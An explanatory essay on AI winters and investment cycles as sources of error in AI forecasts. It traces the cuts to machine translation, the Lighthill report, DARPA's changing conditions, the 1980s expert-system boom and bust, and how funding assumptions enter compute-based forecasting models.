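# AI winters and investment cycles as a source of error in AI forecasts

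## What is an AI winter, and how can one make a forecast wrong?

An AI winter is a lasting fall in funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and in interest in it. AI researchers coined the phrase in 1984, borrowing from "nuclear winter". A few years later, investors, companies and government agencies withdrew much of the money they had put into AI during the 1980s. Writers on the subject all count that episode as a winter, but they disagree about how long it lasted. Online summaries have put its end as early as 1993, while the historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, describes a slump of two decades. Writers also disagree about whether there was an earlier winter in the 1970s, and about how deep a fall has to be to count as one.

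AI winters matter for forecasting because AI progress costs money, and the cost has been rising. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of a leading training run (the process in which an AI system learns from data) at about $500 million, and cited projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. So a prediction that a system will exist by 2030 usually depends on an assumption, often unstated, that somebody will pay for it. The system arrives later than predicted if there is less money than the forecaster assumed, and earlier if there is more.

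### Money, interest and progress

People use "winter" to mean less money for AI, less interest in it, or slower technical progress. These have often happened separately, but people casually treat them as one, as if a cut in funding must mean that the public has lost interest and research has stopped.

Interest in AI grew during the 1970s, even as the generous military grants that the leading American laboratories had relied on came with tighter conditions. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh found that membership of the main professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than budgets, so this growth doesn't show that the big laboratories were well funded, but it does show that their troubles didn't extend to the whole field.

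After the bust of the late 1980s, funding for AI and interest in it fell, but progress continued, as Haigh's *Between the Booms* recounts in Communications of the ACM. Investors stopped backing AI startups, grants became harder to win, and attendance at AI conferences dropped from a 1986 peak to a low around 1999. In the same years, speech recognition moved from laboratory research to consumer products. A group at IBM had stopped writing grammar rules and instead let a program learn from a large body of text which words tend to follow which. By about 1992 such statistical methods had become mainstream in language research, and by the end of the decade an ordinary home computer could take dictation. Bell Labs trained neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many connections) to read handwritten digits, and the technology went into commercial cheque-reading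 machines in 1996.

This work continued for several reasons. The boom had centred on expert systems, programs that apply rules from human specialists, whereas speech and digit recognition had sponsors with their own reasons to fund them. IBM wanted customers for its mainframes, and the US Postal Service wanted machines that could read ZIP codes. Processors and storage became cheaper regardless of AI budgets. Haigh also argues that the loss of faith in the old approaches made room for new ones. Much of the research went on under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition, so anyone who counted only work labelled "AI" would have missed it.

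The winter still did harm. Fewer grants meant fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and neural networks stayed on the margins until the 2010s. Nobody can say how much sooner they would have matured with better funding. The slump was not worldwide, however. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Falling interest in AI was also a poor predictor of what came next. Haigh uses Google's index of English text to show that by 2010, mentions of AI had dropped to less than a third of their peak rate and were still dropping. Two years later AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, easily beat its rivals in an image-recognition contest, and a new investment boom followed.

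Progress probably depends more on funding now than it did in the 1990s. Researchers then could do important work on machines their employers already owned, but developers of today's most advanced systems need far more hardware.

### From money to capability

Funding pays for researchers, time to experiment, and compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. More compute lets developers train larger models on more data and lets researchers run more experiments, which is how they find better algorithms. According to Bengio and colleagues, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year.

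Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set out the link between compute and capability as a small mathematical model. They measure capability by the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. The time horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, and on a multiplier, A, for the quality of the algorithms:

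Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute that researchers spend on experiments, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ governs how strongly extra experiments pay off, and β, which is positive, allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Two more assumptions finish the argument. Training compute and experimental compute grow in step, and F is a power law, meaning that if A × C doubles, Y always rises by the same factor. It follows that

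growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. Halve the growth rate of compute and the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months; with compute growing half as fast, it would have doubled every fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in size. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, with some flattening at the top, which they regard as consistent with the theory but not decisive. Their larger assumption is that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without extra hardware. If one happened, progress would depend much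 less on continued funding than the model implies.

The model also helps distinguish a slowdown from a stop. In the equation for algorithms, dA/dt stays above zero as long as researchers have any compute for experiments. If E stayed flat, algorithms would keep improving, though by a smaller percentage each year. Similarly, a company that halves its chip purchases still owns the chips it bought before, so apart from failures and retirements, it ends the year with more chips than it had at the start.

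The links in this chain work at very different speeds. A developer with cash can get more compute fairly quickly by taking a larger share of existing chips. Bengio and colleagues report one estimate that a single AI company holds between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. Algorithms also respond quickly. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, half of the adjustment to a new rate of compute growth takes months, although the model leaves out the time needed to train and release a system. Raising the world's total supply of chips is much slower, since a new chip factory takes three to five years to build. Training people also takes years, so some of the damage from a cut in research grants may appear long after the cut.

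Deployment, or putting a system to use outside the laboratory, requires more money and is often slow. Bengio and colleagues note that software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors. Revenue comes largely from deployment, so investors may wait a long time to learn whether a capable system will make money. If it doesn't, companies may cut their spending sharply, and the fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow. Technical progress doesn't guarantee revenue. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as expected from its extra compute.

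These delays make a forecaster's evidence harder to interpret. In the first year of a bust, new systems would still come from training runs and data centres that companies paid for during the boom.

Some forecasters use the chain to calculate a date. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains the best-known example, a model that the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a sufficiently capable system, then projected when a developer could afford it from three trends: better algorithms, cheaper compute and rising willingness to spend. Willingness to spend is the most that a developer will pay for the compute of one training run. Dividing it by the price of a FLOP gives the size of the largest training run that anyone would pay for. If willingness to spend turns out to be a tenth of what the forecaster assumed,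 that run is ten times smaller, and the system arrives later, once cheaper chips and better algorithms have made up the difference. If those two together bring a threefold gain every year, the delay would be about two years.

It also matters which event a forecast is about. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do virtually any cognitive task a human can. Others concern transformative AI, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defines as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some surveys define it by a rate of economic growth instead. Cotra, in an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), said that a transformative system need not be full AGI. Cotra's model estimates the cost of training one system that would transform the economy if people used copies of it everywhere. AGI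 could exist in a laboratory, but an economic transformation also requires somebody to pay for the copies, so a funding bust could delay it even after the technical problem was solved.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption, such as continued funding, holds. An unconditional forecast accounts for all the ways the future may go, including a funding bust.

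Economists have long had to deal with this distinction because a central bank's inflation forecast depends on interest rates that the bank controls. Suppose a bank forecasts 4% inflation if it leaves rates alone, but then raises them, and inflation comes in at 2%. The forecast may still have been sound. If inflation had reached 4% despite the rise in rates, the forecast would have looked excellent, but there would have been reason to suspect the model behind it. Faust and Leeper (2005), in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports*, observe that economists nonetheless tend to score central bank forecasts as if they were unconditional. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) recommends that a bank that can't disclose the rates it expects use a rate path consistent with its own model, which makes the forecast unconditional, rather than an assumption that may not be appropriate.

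Funding has the same role in AI forecasts as the interest rate, but this condition is not independent of the outcome, because investors respond to progress. Disappointing systems make investors more likely to cut funding, and the cut then slows the next systems.

It is easy to forget that a forecast depends on continued investment. Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts in which the largest training runs of 2030 could use 125 times as much compute as today's, with enough energy, chips and data to make that possible. In their technical discussion of chip supply, they add the condition "if investment is sustained", and they name doubt about investment as a major reason why future capabilities are uncertain. A reader who remembers only the 125-fold growth is in effect assuming that there is no chance of a funding bust. The same mistake can lead a reader to expect too little growth, when a forecast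 assumes cautious spending and companies then spend far more.

Forecasters can guard against this by publishing a model's output and their own judgement as separate figures, as AI Futures Project does with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model, limits on investment, chips and energy can slow the growth of inputs, but the group doesn't treat the output as its final view. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, moved his median date from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. Scenarios are less helpful. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, has drawn up four for AI in 2030, and a significant drop in investment is among the possible causes of the one in which progress stalls. It judges all four plausible but doesn't give each a probability, so they remain conditional forecasts.

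Forecasters can misread funding in three ways. They may assume that a boom will continue and count on money that never comes. They may assume that a dip will continue, as anyone looking at the figures for 2010 might have done, and miss the recovery. Or they may mistake a fall in investment for a halt in progress, when research can continue with the chips, people and ideas that earlier investment paid for.

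## Did AI funding really collapse in the 1970s?

Many histories of AI describe a first winter from about 1974 to 1980. In these accounts, researchers promised thinking machines, failed to build them, and lost their funding in Britain and the United States. A typical account, Technology's Stories' *AI evolution*, says the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) "sobered up and began to cut AI funding". ARPA was the Pentagon's research agency and by far the largest sponsor of AI. It became DARPA in 1972, when "Defense" was added to its name.

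The story of a collapse is partly right, since the promises were extravagant and several programmes did lose their funding. But the cuts came in different years and for different reasons, and most hit particular projects rather than the whole field.

An online history called *The Lighthill Report* recounts two of the best-known predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Simon had made a more sweeping forecast in 1960, which Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM. He predicted that in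 "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations, leaving more people to work as "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers".

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The first big cut was to machine translation, which American agencies had funded since the 1950s, largely because they wanted to read Russian science. In 1963 the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation jointly asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

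ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) strongly criticized machine translation. Nobody had translated general scientific text by machine without human editing, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of it. In one test, people reading unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. A project at Georgetown University still needed human editors after eight years, which made its translations slower and more expensive than ordinary ones. The government also didn't need machine translation, because it had more translators than work for them.

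The committee counted $19.8 million in government spending on this research: $11.9 million from the Department of Defense, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, puts American spending on translation research itself at closer to $12 million to $13 million. The official total also included computer equipment, a British research group, loosely related linguistics and $59,000 for the committee itself.

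Several American machine translation projects had ended before the ALPAC report, which has a reputation for killing the field. Georgetown received nothing after 1963, and Harvard's project stopped in 1964. Others continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. According to Hutchins, ALPAC did mark the end of substantial American funding for some twenty years, but spending by the Air Force, the biggest single sponsor, had already been erratic for years. The Air Force cut its annual spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, raised it to about $2 million in 1964, and cut it again to $680,000 in 1965, before the report came out.

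The committee also wanted the underlying science to continue. Shortly before publication, some at the Academy feared that readers would take the report as a reason to end all support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. They asked Pierce to estimate what the field needed. He recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year, more than the roughly $2 million a year the agencies had been spending on translation.

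### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council was the main public funder of university science in Britain. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. Lighthill delivered the review in 1972, and the council published it the next year. In the review, *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) presented his view as that of a lay person who had spent two months with the literature. McCarthy, who was at Stanford, noted in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill referred to many researchers but to no specific papers of theirs.

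Lighthill divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that consisted largely of work on robots. He supported automation and brain modelling but thought the bridge had failed. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at each step, looking five steps ahead means checking 100,000 sequences, and looking ten steps ahead means checking ten billion. A computer that is a hundred times faster can look only two steps further in the same time.

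In the standard account, the council then ended support for AI at most British universities, and work continued at only a few, such as Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. That account doesn't include the amount of money cut.

Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's private papers to show that the review was less independent than it appeared. The council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer about its direction, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls "quite a strong steer". Haigh, who cites Agar's study, goes further and says that the council commissioned the review to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. Agar also traces the verdict to Lighthill's career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. A robot built to study intelligence in general was likely to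 fare badly by that standard.

Later events fit the idea of a quarrel with one laboratory. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, while Michie "moved to the sidelines". That year Roger Needham, a computer scientist who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a review that recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

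Lighthill's technical criticism could still be right. Haigh explains that researchers who applied the new mathematics of computational complexity to AI found that many of its central problems were intractable in this way. But the council had its own reasons for wanting a critical report, so the British cut is poor evidence that technical disappointment alone makes funders withdraw.

### The Pentagon's new conditions

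In the United States, the pressure on funding began before Lighthill wrote his report. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in response to worries about the military's influence on university science. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the amendment restricted the Department of Defense to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. Congress loosened the rule the following year, requiring only that the Secretary of Defense consider the research potentially related to a military function.

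Accounts of the supposed winter often date the restriction too late. Haigh places it in 1973 and connects it with ARPA's change of name, although the amendment passed in 1969 and the name changed in 1972. The date matters because a law passed in 1969 can't easily explain a collapse that began in 1974. The law probably worked more slowly, by getting programme managers into the habit of asking for military uses.

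Also in 1969, Lawrence Roberts took charge of the ARPA office that funded computing and gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line. Researchers now had to write interim reports and show tangible results. The National Research Council found that the money going to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford still did not "diminish much". But the roboticist Hans Moravec remembered talk at DARPA of cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

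Robotics clearly did lose funding. Lighthill's report prompted the Department of Defense to set up its own panel on DARPA's AI programme. The panel raised some of the same doubts, and DARPA then moved funds out of robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had built the mobile robot Shakey, a project that required basic research in vision, planning and language at once.

The end of DARPA's speech-understanding programme is the best-documented of the American cuts. Roberts started the programme in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He gave it $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund it for five more. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers recommended aiming instead for 1,000 words, only a few speakers and no background noise.

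Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the programme's goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had settled the details of the test in advance. Some DARPA managers decided that the programme had failed, and the agency did not fund the second five years. According to the National Research Council, the programme had run its full first term, although some online histories say that DARPA cancelled a $3 million contract in 1974. DARPA didn't return to large-scale speech research until 1984.

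It's hard to say how much this gap delayed speech recognition. IBM kept working on the problem and hired James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical approach as students at Carnegie Mellon during the DARPA programme. At IBM, their program took about an hour of mainframe time to decode one sentence. More DARPA money could have paid for better methods, but it wouldn't have made the computer much faster.

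### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh argues that these setbacks did not amount to a winter. Histories of the period concentrate on a few elite laboratories, whose researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Those laboratories were also the ones that had received easy money from ARPA, so the new conditions affected them most. Haigh looked for evidence about researchers elsewhere.

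The best evidence is the membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's (ACM) AI interest group, which, as described earlier, nearly tripled between 1973 and mid-1978. It had already roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, so it grew about 19% a year before the supposed winter and about 23% a year during it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the growth of computing alone does not explain the group's growth. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to the group.

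Other evidence also suggests that the field grew during the 1970s. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in Google's index of English text through the decade. Its frequency had stopped rising in the mid-1960s, which histories usually describe as a golden age. The field's main international conference drew nearly 1,000 people in 1977, and American researchers founded their own AI association in 1979.

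This evidence rules out a general collapse of interest, but membership is a poor measure of budgets because a student without a grant counts as much as the head of a large laboratory. Mentions in print have a similar weakness, since a book attacking AI counts as much as one praising it, and critics were publishing such books.

A year-by-year record of AI spending through the 1970s would nearly settle the question, but the National Research Council's federal totals start only in 1984, at $106 million, when the next boom was already under way. The council's finding that funding for the three leading universities held up supports Haigh. However, that finding describes the changes under Roberts, who left in 1973, so it may not apply to the middle of the decade.

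A thousand new enthusiasts at smaller universities couldn't replace SRI's robotics programme, since few places had the computers or staff for a project that large. DARPA backed away from complete robots and funded vision, speech and language as separate problems. This may well have delayed the most ambitious work by years, even as the field as a whole kept growing. But combinatorial explosion and slow computers would have held that work back on any budget, so the length of the cut isn't a good measure of the delay it caused.

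Haigh is probably right about the field as a whole. The 1970s brought tighter conditions and losses at a few laboratories, but no lasting fall in both funding and interest. Machine translation after 1966 is a better candidate for an early winter, though only in one branch of research. American funding for it stayed low for about two decades, and Hutchins writes that for years an interest in the subject was "almost shameful".

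### Why a few decisions could do so much damage

AI depended on very few sponsors. ARPA reportedly spent more on it in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA awarded the money without formal competition or a requirement for specific results. At MIT, for example, a computing project called Project MAC put about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget into AI, with few set objectives. This arrangement gave researchers great freedom, but it also meant that a new ARPA director or a new law could change the terms for most of the field.

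Haigh gives three reasons why AI was so exposed. The early work was concentrated in a handful of well-connected laboratories, it needed large and expensive computers, and it produced little that companies could sell. The lack of products was probably the most important, because a product would have attracted other sponsors. IBM had supported some of the earliest AI research, but an internal report in about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for the field.

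An earlier computing project shows the value of a second sponsor. According to the National Research Council, the Office of Naval Research planned in 1951 to cut the annual budget of Whirlwind, a pioneering computer at MIT, from $1.15 million to $250,000. Whirlwind survived because the Air Force wanted it for air defence.

If a field's only sponsor has a one-in-ten chance of leaving in a given year, the field has a one-in-ten chance of losing all its funding that year. With three such sponsors deciding independently, the chance falls to one in a thousand. But AI's sponsors did not decide independently. Three agencies relied on the same committee for their view of machine translation, and Lighthill's report for a British council helped to set off a review at the Pentagon.

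Researchers' dependence on a few wealthy sponsors also encouraged them to exaggerate, because they had to persuade those sponsors that a spectacular success was close. Moravec recalled that colleagues who had promised DARPA too much felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. Forecasts made under this pressure were partly attempts to win funding, and each one that failed gave sceptical officials another reason to cut it.

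### Counting winters

The number of past AI winters depends on what counts as one. If a winter requires a lasting fall in both funding and interest across the whole field, only the bust of the late 1980s clearly qualifies. Including the 1970s squeeze on the leading laboratories makes two, and including machine translation makes three. The base rate over the seventy years since the field's founding workshop in 1956 could therefore be anywhere from one winter in seventy years to one in about twenty-three.

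The right count depends partly on what is being forecast. ALPAC concerned one application, so it should carry little weight in a forecast of total AI investment. It should matter much more when predicting progress in a single line of research, because one branch can lose its funding for twenty years while the rest of the field expands.

The early cuts also differed in kind from a market bust. Congress, a British research council and a few American agencies made them, for reasons that included the Vietnam War and a dispute over one laboratory in Edinburgh. Private investors played little part because they had put very little money into AI before the 1980s.

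## Why did the AI boom of the 1980s end in a bust?

Private investors began to invest heavily in AI in the early 1980s, when companies found a use for expert systems. An expert system combines if-then rules from human specialists with an inference engine, a program that works out which rules apply to a given case. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites estimates of about $1 billion in commercial investment in 1985 alone. By the end of the decade, sales had slumped, DARPA had abandoned its best-known AI project, and investors no longer wanted to back AI startups.

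### Expert systems and XCON

Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built some of the first expert systems, including Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts, wrote draft rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the expert what to change. Feigenbaum believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

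The Stanford group also separated Mycin's inference engine from its medical rules, leaving a "shell" that others could fill with rules about a different subject. If Feigenbaum was right, a company could cheaply copy the knowledge of its scarcest experts, and a software firm could sell the same shell to every industry.

The best evidence that this could pay came from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold VAX minicomputers in many combinations of parts. DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program to check its orders. John McDermott, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, then built an expert system for the job, first called R1 and later XCON. McDermott (1981) explains in *R1* that the program took a customer's order, made any additions and substitutions it needed, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. A simplified rule might be "if the order has a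 disk drive but no cable for it, add the cable". DEC's factories began using the program regularly in January 1980.

XCON's first release had only 480 rules. Haigh writes in *Communications of the ACM* that almost every textbook or magazine discussion of expert systems mentioned that XCON had cut months from delivery times. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives a lower figure of $25 million a year for XCON alone, but either sum would have impressed an executive with a similar problem. It also reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy.

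Startups sold expert system shells, consulting and complete systems. Peter Hart, who co-founded one of these startups in 1983, remembered that a new one seemed to appear every week. Feigenbaum co-founded three. Large companies such as IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use.

### The public programmes

Governments also spent heavily, largely because of Japan. The Japanese government's Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that people could use in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned to present the project as an economic threat and warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He wanted the United States to respond with "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Britain launched the Alvey programme, which restored large-scale public funding for AI after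 the Lighthill cuts, and European countries set up ESPRIT, a joint research programme.

DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes it as a ten-year, billion-dollar programme that covered chips and computer designs as well as AI. DARPA promised an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, software to help the Navy manage battles, and self-driving vehicles for the Army. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster.

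The military products were partly a way to sell the programme. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought technology was too unpredictable for anyone to promise particular applications. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* recounts how DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, promised them anyway because the agency needed that kind of pitch to get a larger computing budget. Cooper got the money, but Congress could now judge a broad research programme by whether a vehicle drove itself.

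Haigh calls the boom a government-funded bubble, though companies probably spent more than governments did, at least in the United States. Spending on Strategic Computing averaged about $100 million a year, only part of it for AI, while a rough estimate puts commercial investment in 1985 at about $1 billion. But public money had a disproportionate influence. For example, DARPA had funded the development of the programming language McDermott used to write XCON.

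### A bust foretold

In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" at its annual meeting. Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, opened it by describing a worst case for the next five years, which he said some people called the "AI Winter". The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI*, by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), shows that he did not think this scenario very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". Most of the scenario later came at least partly true.

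| Drew McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because autonomous vehicles don't work | DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. The wider programme faded away as DARPA turned to high-performance computing |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere, and Japan's government immediately leaves computing | The project missed its most ambitious goals, but the government kept it going until 1992 |
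| Every startup fails | Most makers of specialised AI computers had failed by the early 1990s. Several software firms lasted much longer |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Texas Instruments left the market for AI computers, but DEC still had 59 technical staff on its expert systems in 1989 |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Investors stopped funding startups. Research grants became harder to win but did not disappear |
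| Researchers rename their projects | Many did |

Drew McDermott was right about the direction of every item he described, but the collapse was slower and less complete than the one he described. Haigh's claim that by the end of the decade the disaster was happening "just as described" is therefore too strong. Of the four best-known expert system firms, Carnegie Group lasted until a British company bought it in 1998, and Inference Corporation until its sale in 1999. According to Senator, Teknowledge closed some time between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets only in 2019.

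Another panellist, Ron Ohlander of DARPA, correctly expected a shakeout among AI hardware and expert system companies before long. He also expected government funding to hold steady or grow. In his experience, government computing projects often failed or ran late, but a few important successes were enough to sustain funding. John McDermott, XCON's creator and also a panellist, thought disappointed customers would learn what AI could do and adjust their expectations rather than abandon it.

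Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. He said large companies were filling their AI groups with people who had little training in the subject. When those groups produced less than expected, he thought, company presidents might complain to the Secretary of Defense, and research might lose its public funding too. Corporate and military money might therefore disappear together, even though they looked like separate sources.

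Little evidence supported the boom. In 1984, an audience member asked a panel to name successful expert systems from the past five years other than R1, and said, "I don't see any." John McDermott named several but admitted that he did not know how regularly companies used the ones outside DEC or how much money they saved. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) warned in *Expert Systems* of "unrealistic expectations about the state of the art" and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable projects.

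The researchers at the 1984 meeting could picture a bust, but this did little to help them estimate its probability. Drew McDermott's scenario may have seemed so unlikely because it required many things to go wrong at once. But the startups, the corporate groups and Strategic Computing all relied on expert systems and the same few specialists, so trouble for one made trouble for the others more likely.

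### What went wrong

Maintenance was the most basic problem. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway 1987) reported that XCON had grown from 480 rules to 6,200 by 1987, and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly sixty a week. Each change could affect how other rules behaved. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC was developing a new programming language for its successor.

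DEC could probably afford this. If each of its 59 maintenance staff cost $100,000 a year, the total would have been about $6 million, far below either estimate of the savings. But few companies had such an expensive problem to solve. They bought software to replace scarce experts, but then had to hire other experts to maintain it.

The systems also gave unreliable answers to cases at the edge of their rules, and they could not learn. Even a good system might save little, because it often handled only a small part of someone's job. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which takes up a small share of a doctor's time. Selling shells was a poor business because most of the cost of an expert system lay in collecting the knowledge, which a shell did not include.

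Too few people knew how to do this work. Schank told the 1984 panel that a DARPA official had told him the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it. Under those conditions, extra funding raises salaries faster than it produces results. The money also drew people out of research, since startups and large companies offered easier and better-paid work than university laboratories did. Senator suggests that the shortage also made AI specialists complacent. Articles of the time implied that they could choose their sponsors, which probably discouraged some future sponsors.

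The market for Lisp machines collapsed because they could not keep up with general-purpose workstations. American researchers wrote most of their AI programs in Lisp, which ordinary computers ran slowly. Two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Incorporated, therefore sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, and Texas Instruments and Xerox also entered the market. Then Sun and Apollo brought out general-purpose workstations, which had far more customers.

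Lisp machine sales fell more than AI work did. A laboratory that replaced a Lisp machine with a Sun workstation could continue the same research for less money. The Lisp machine supplier went bankrupt because computing had become cheaper, which is normally good for AI progress.

Military funding fell partly because of missed goals. DARPA ended its autonomous land vehicle project, the showpiece of the Strategic Computing programme, after about four years. New management may have mattered too. Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987, just before the vehicle project ended, according to the list of officials in *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). Roland and Shiman, quoted by Haigh, write that the agency's leaders chose "simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet".

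Federal budget cuts under President Reagan also played a part, and they would have put pressure on DARPA even if the vehicle had worked. The two causes are hard to separate. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but later withdrew its support, and they never got full access to the agency's records. They found that even veterans of Strategic Computing disagreed about its goals and achievements.

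### Why relational databases did better

Haigh points out that relational databases, which store information in linked tables, reached the market at about the same time as expert systems and in much the same way. Both started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Researchers in universities and companies then built impressive prototypes, and startups with close university ties sold the technology as software that customers could adapt to their own needs. Both also won their inventors Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science. But database companies thrived, and one, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

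This makes some explanations of the AI bust less convincing, since investors weren't turning away from ambitious software in general and academic founders could build lasting companies. The difference seems to be what customers had to do after they bought the product. Haigh argues that most companies struggled to develop the skills that expert systems required. A company with a database could fill it with records its staff already kept, such as orders and payments, while one with an expert system shell had to extract knowledge from its specialists, turn it into rules and keep those rules up to date.

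Two technologies are a small sample, and it is easy to find a reason for one's success after the fact. Still, the comparison supports the view that maintenance costs and the shortage of specialists did the most damage to the commercial market. Budget cuts and missed military goals explain why DARPA withdrew, but not why private customers stopped buying.

Sales of products called "expert systems" fell by more than the use of the technique did. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products. During the 1990s, developers sold much the same idea under the name "business logic", and rules became central to network security.

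### What continued through the winter

Strategic Computing left useful work behind. DARPA funded Navlab, a self-driving vehicle project at Carnegie Mellon whose research became an important foundation for later autonomous vehicles. DARPA's speech recognition work also went well.

The most important advances for modern AI came from outside the expert system business. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation, a method for training neural networks with several layers. The method works backwards from the network's errors to calculate how much to adjust each connection. The neural network conference now known as NeurIPS began in 1987, the year the Lisp machine market collapsed. In 1988 Judea Pearl published a book on Bayesian networks, which let a program update its probability estimates as evidence arrives. IBM's speech researchers extended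 their statistical methods to machine translation in the late 1980s.

Some of this work escaped the AI winter because few people thought of it as AI. IBM did not call its speech research AI. Leading AI textbooks of the 1980s barely covered neural networks or left them out, and many people who studied them were engineers, physicists or psychologists.

Universities reacted more slowly than investors. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established AI professors left the field in large numbers. In 1991 the main American computing societies listed AI and robotics among the ten subjects that every computer science student should study.

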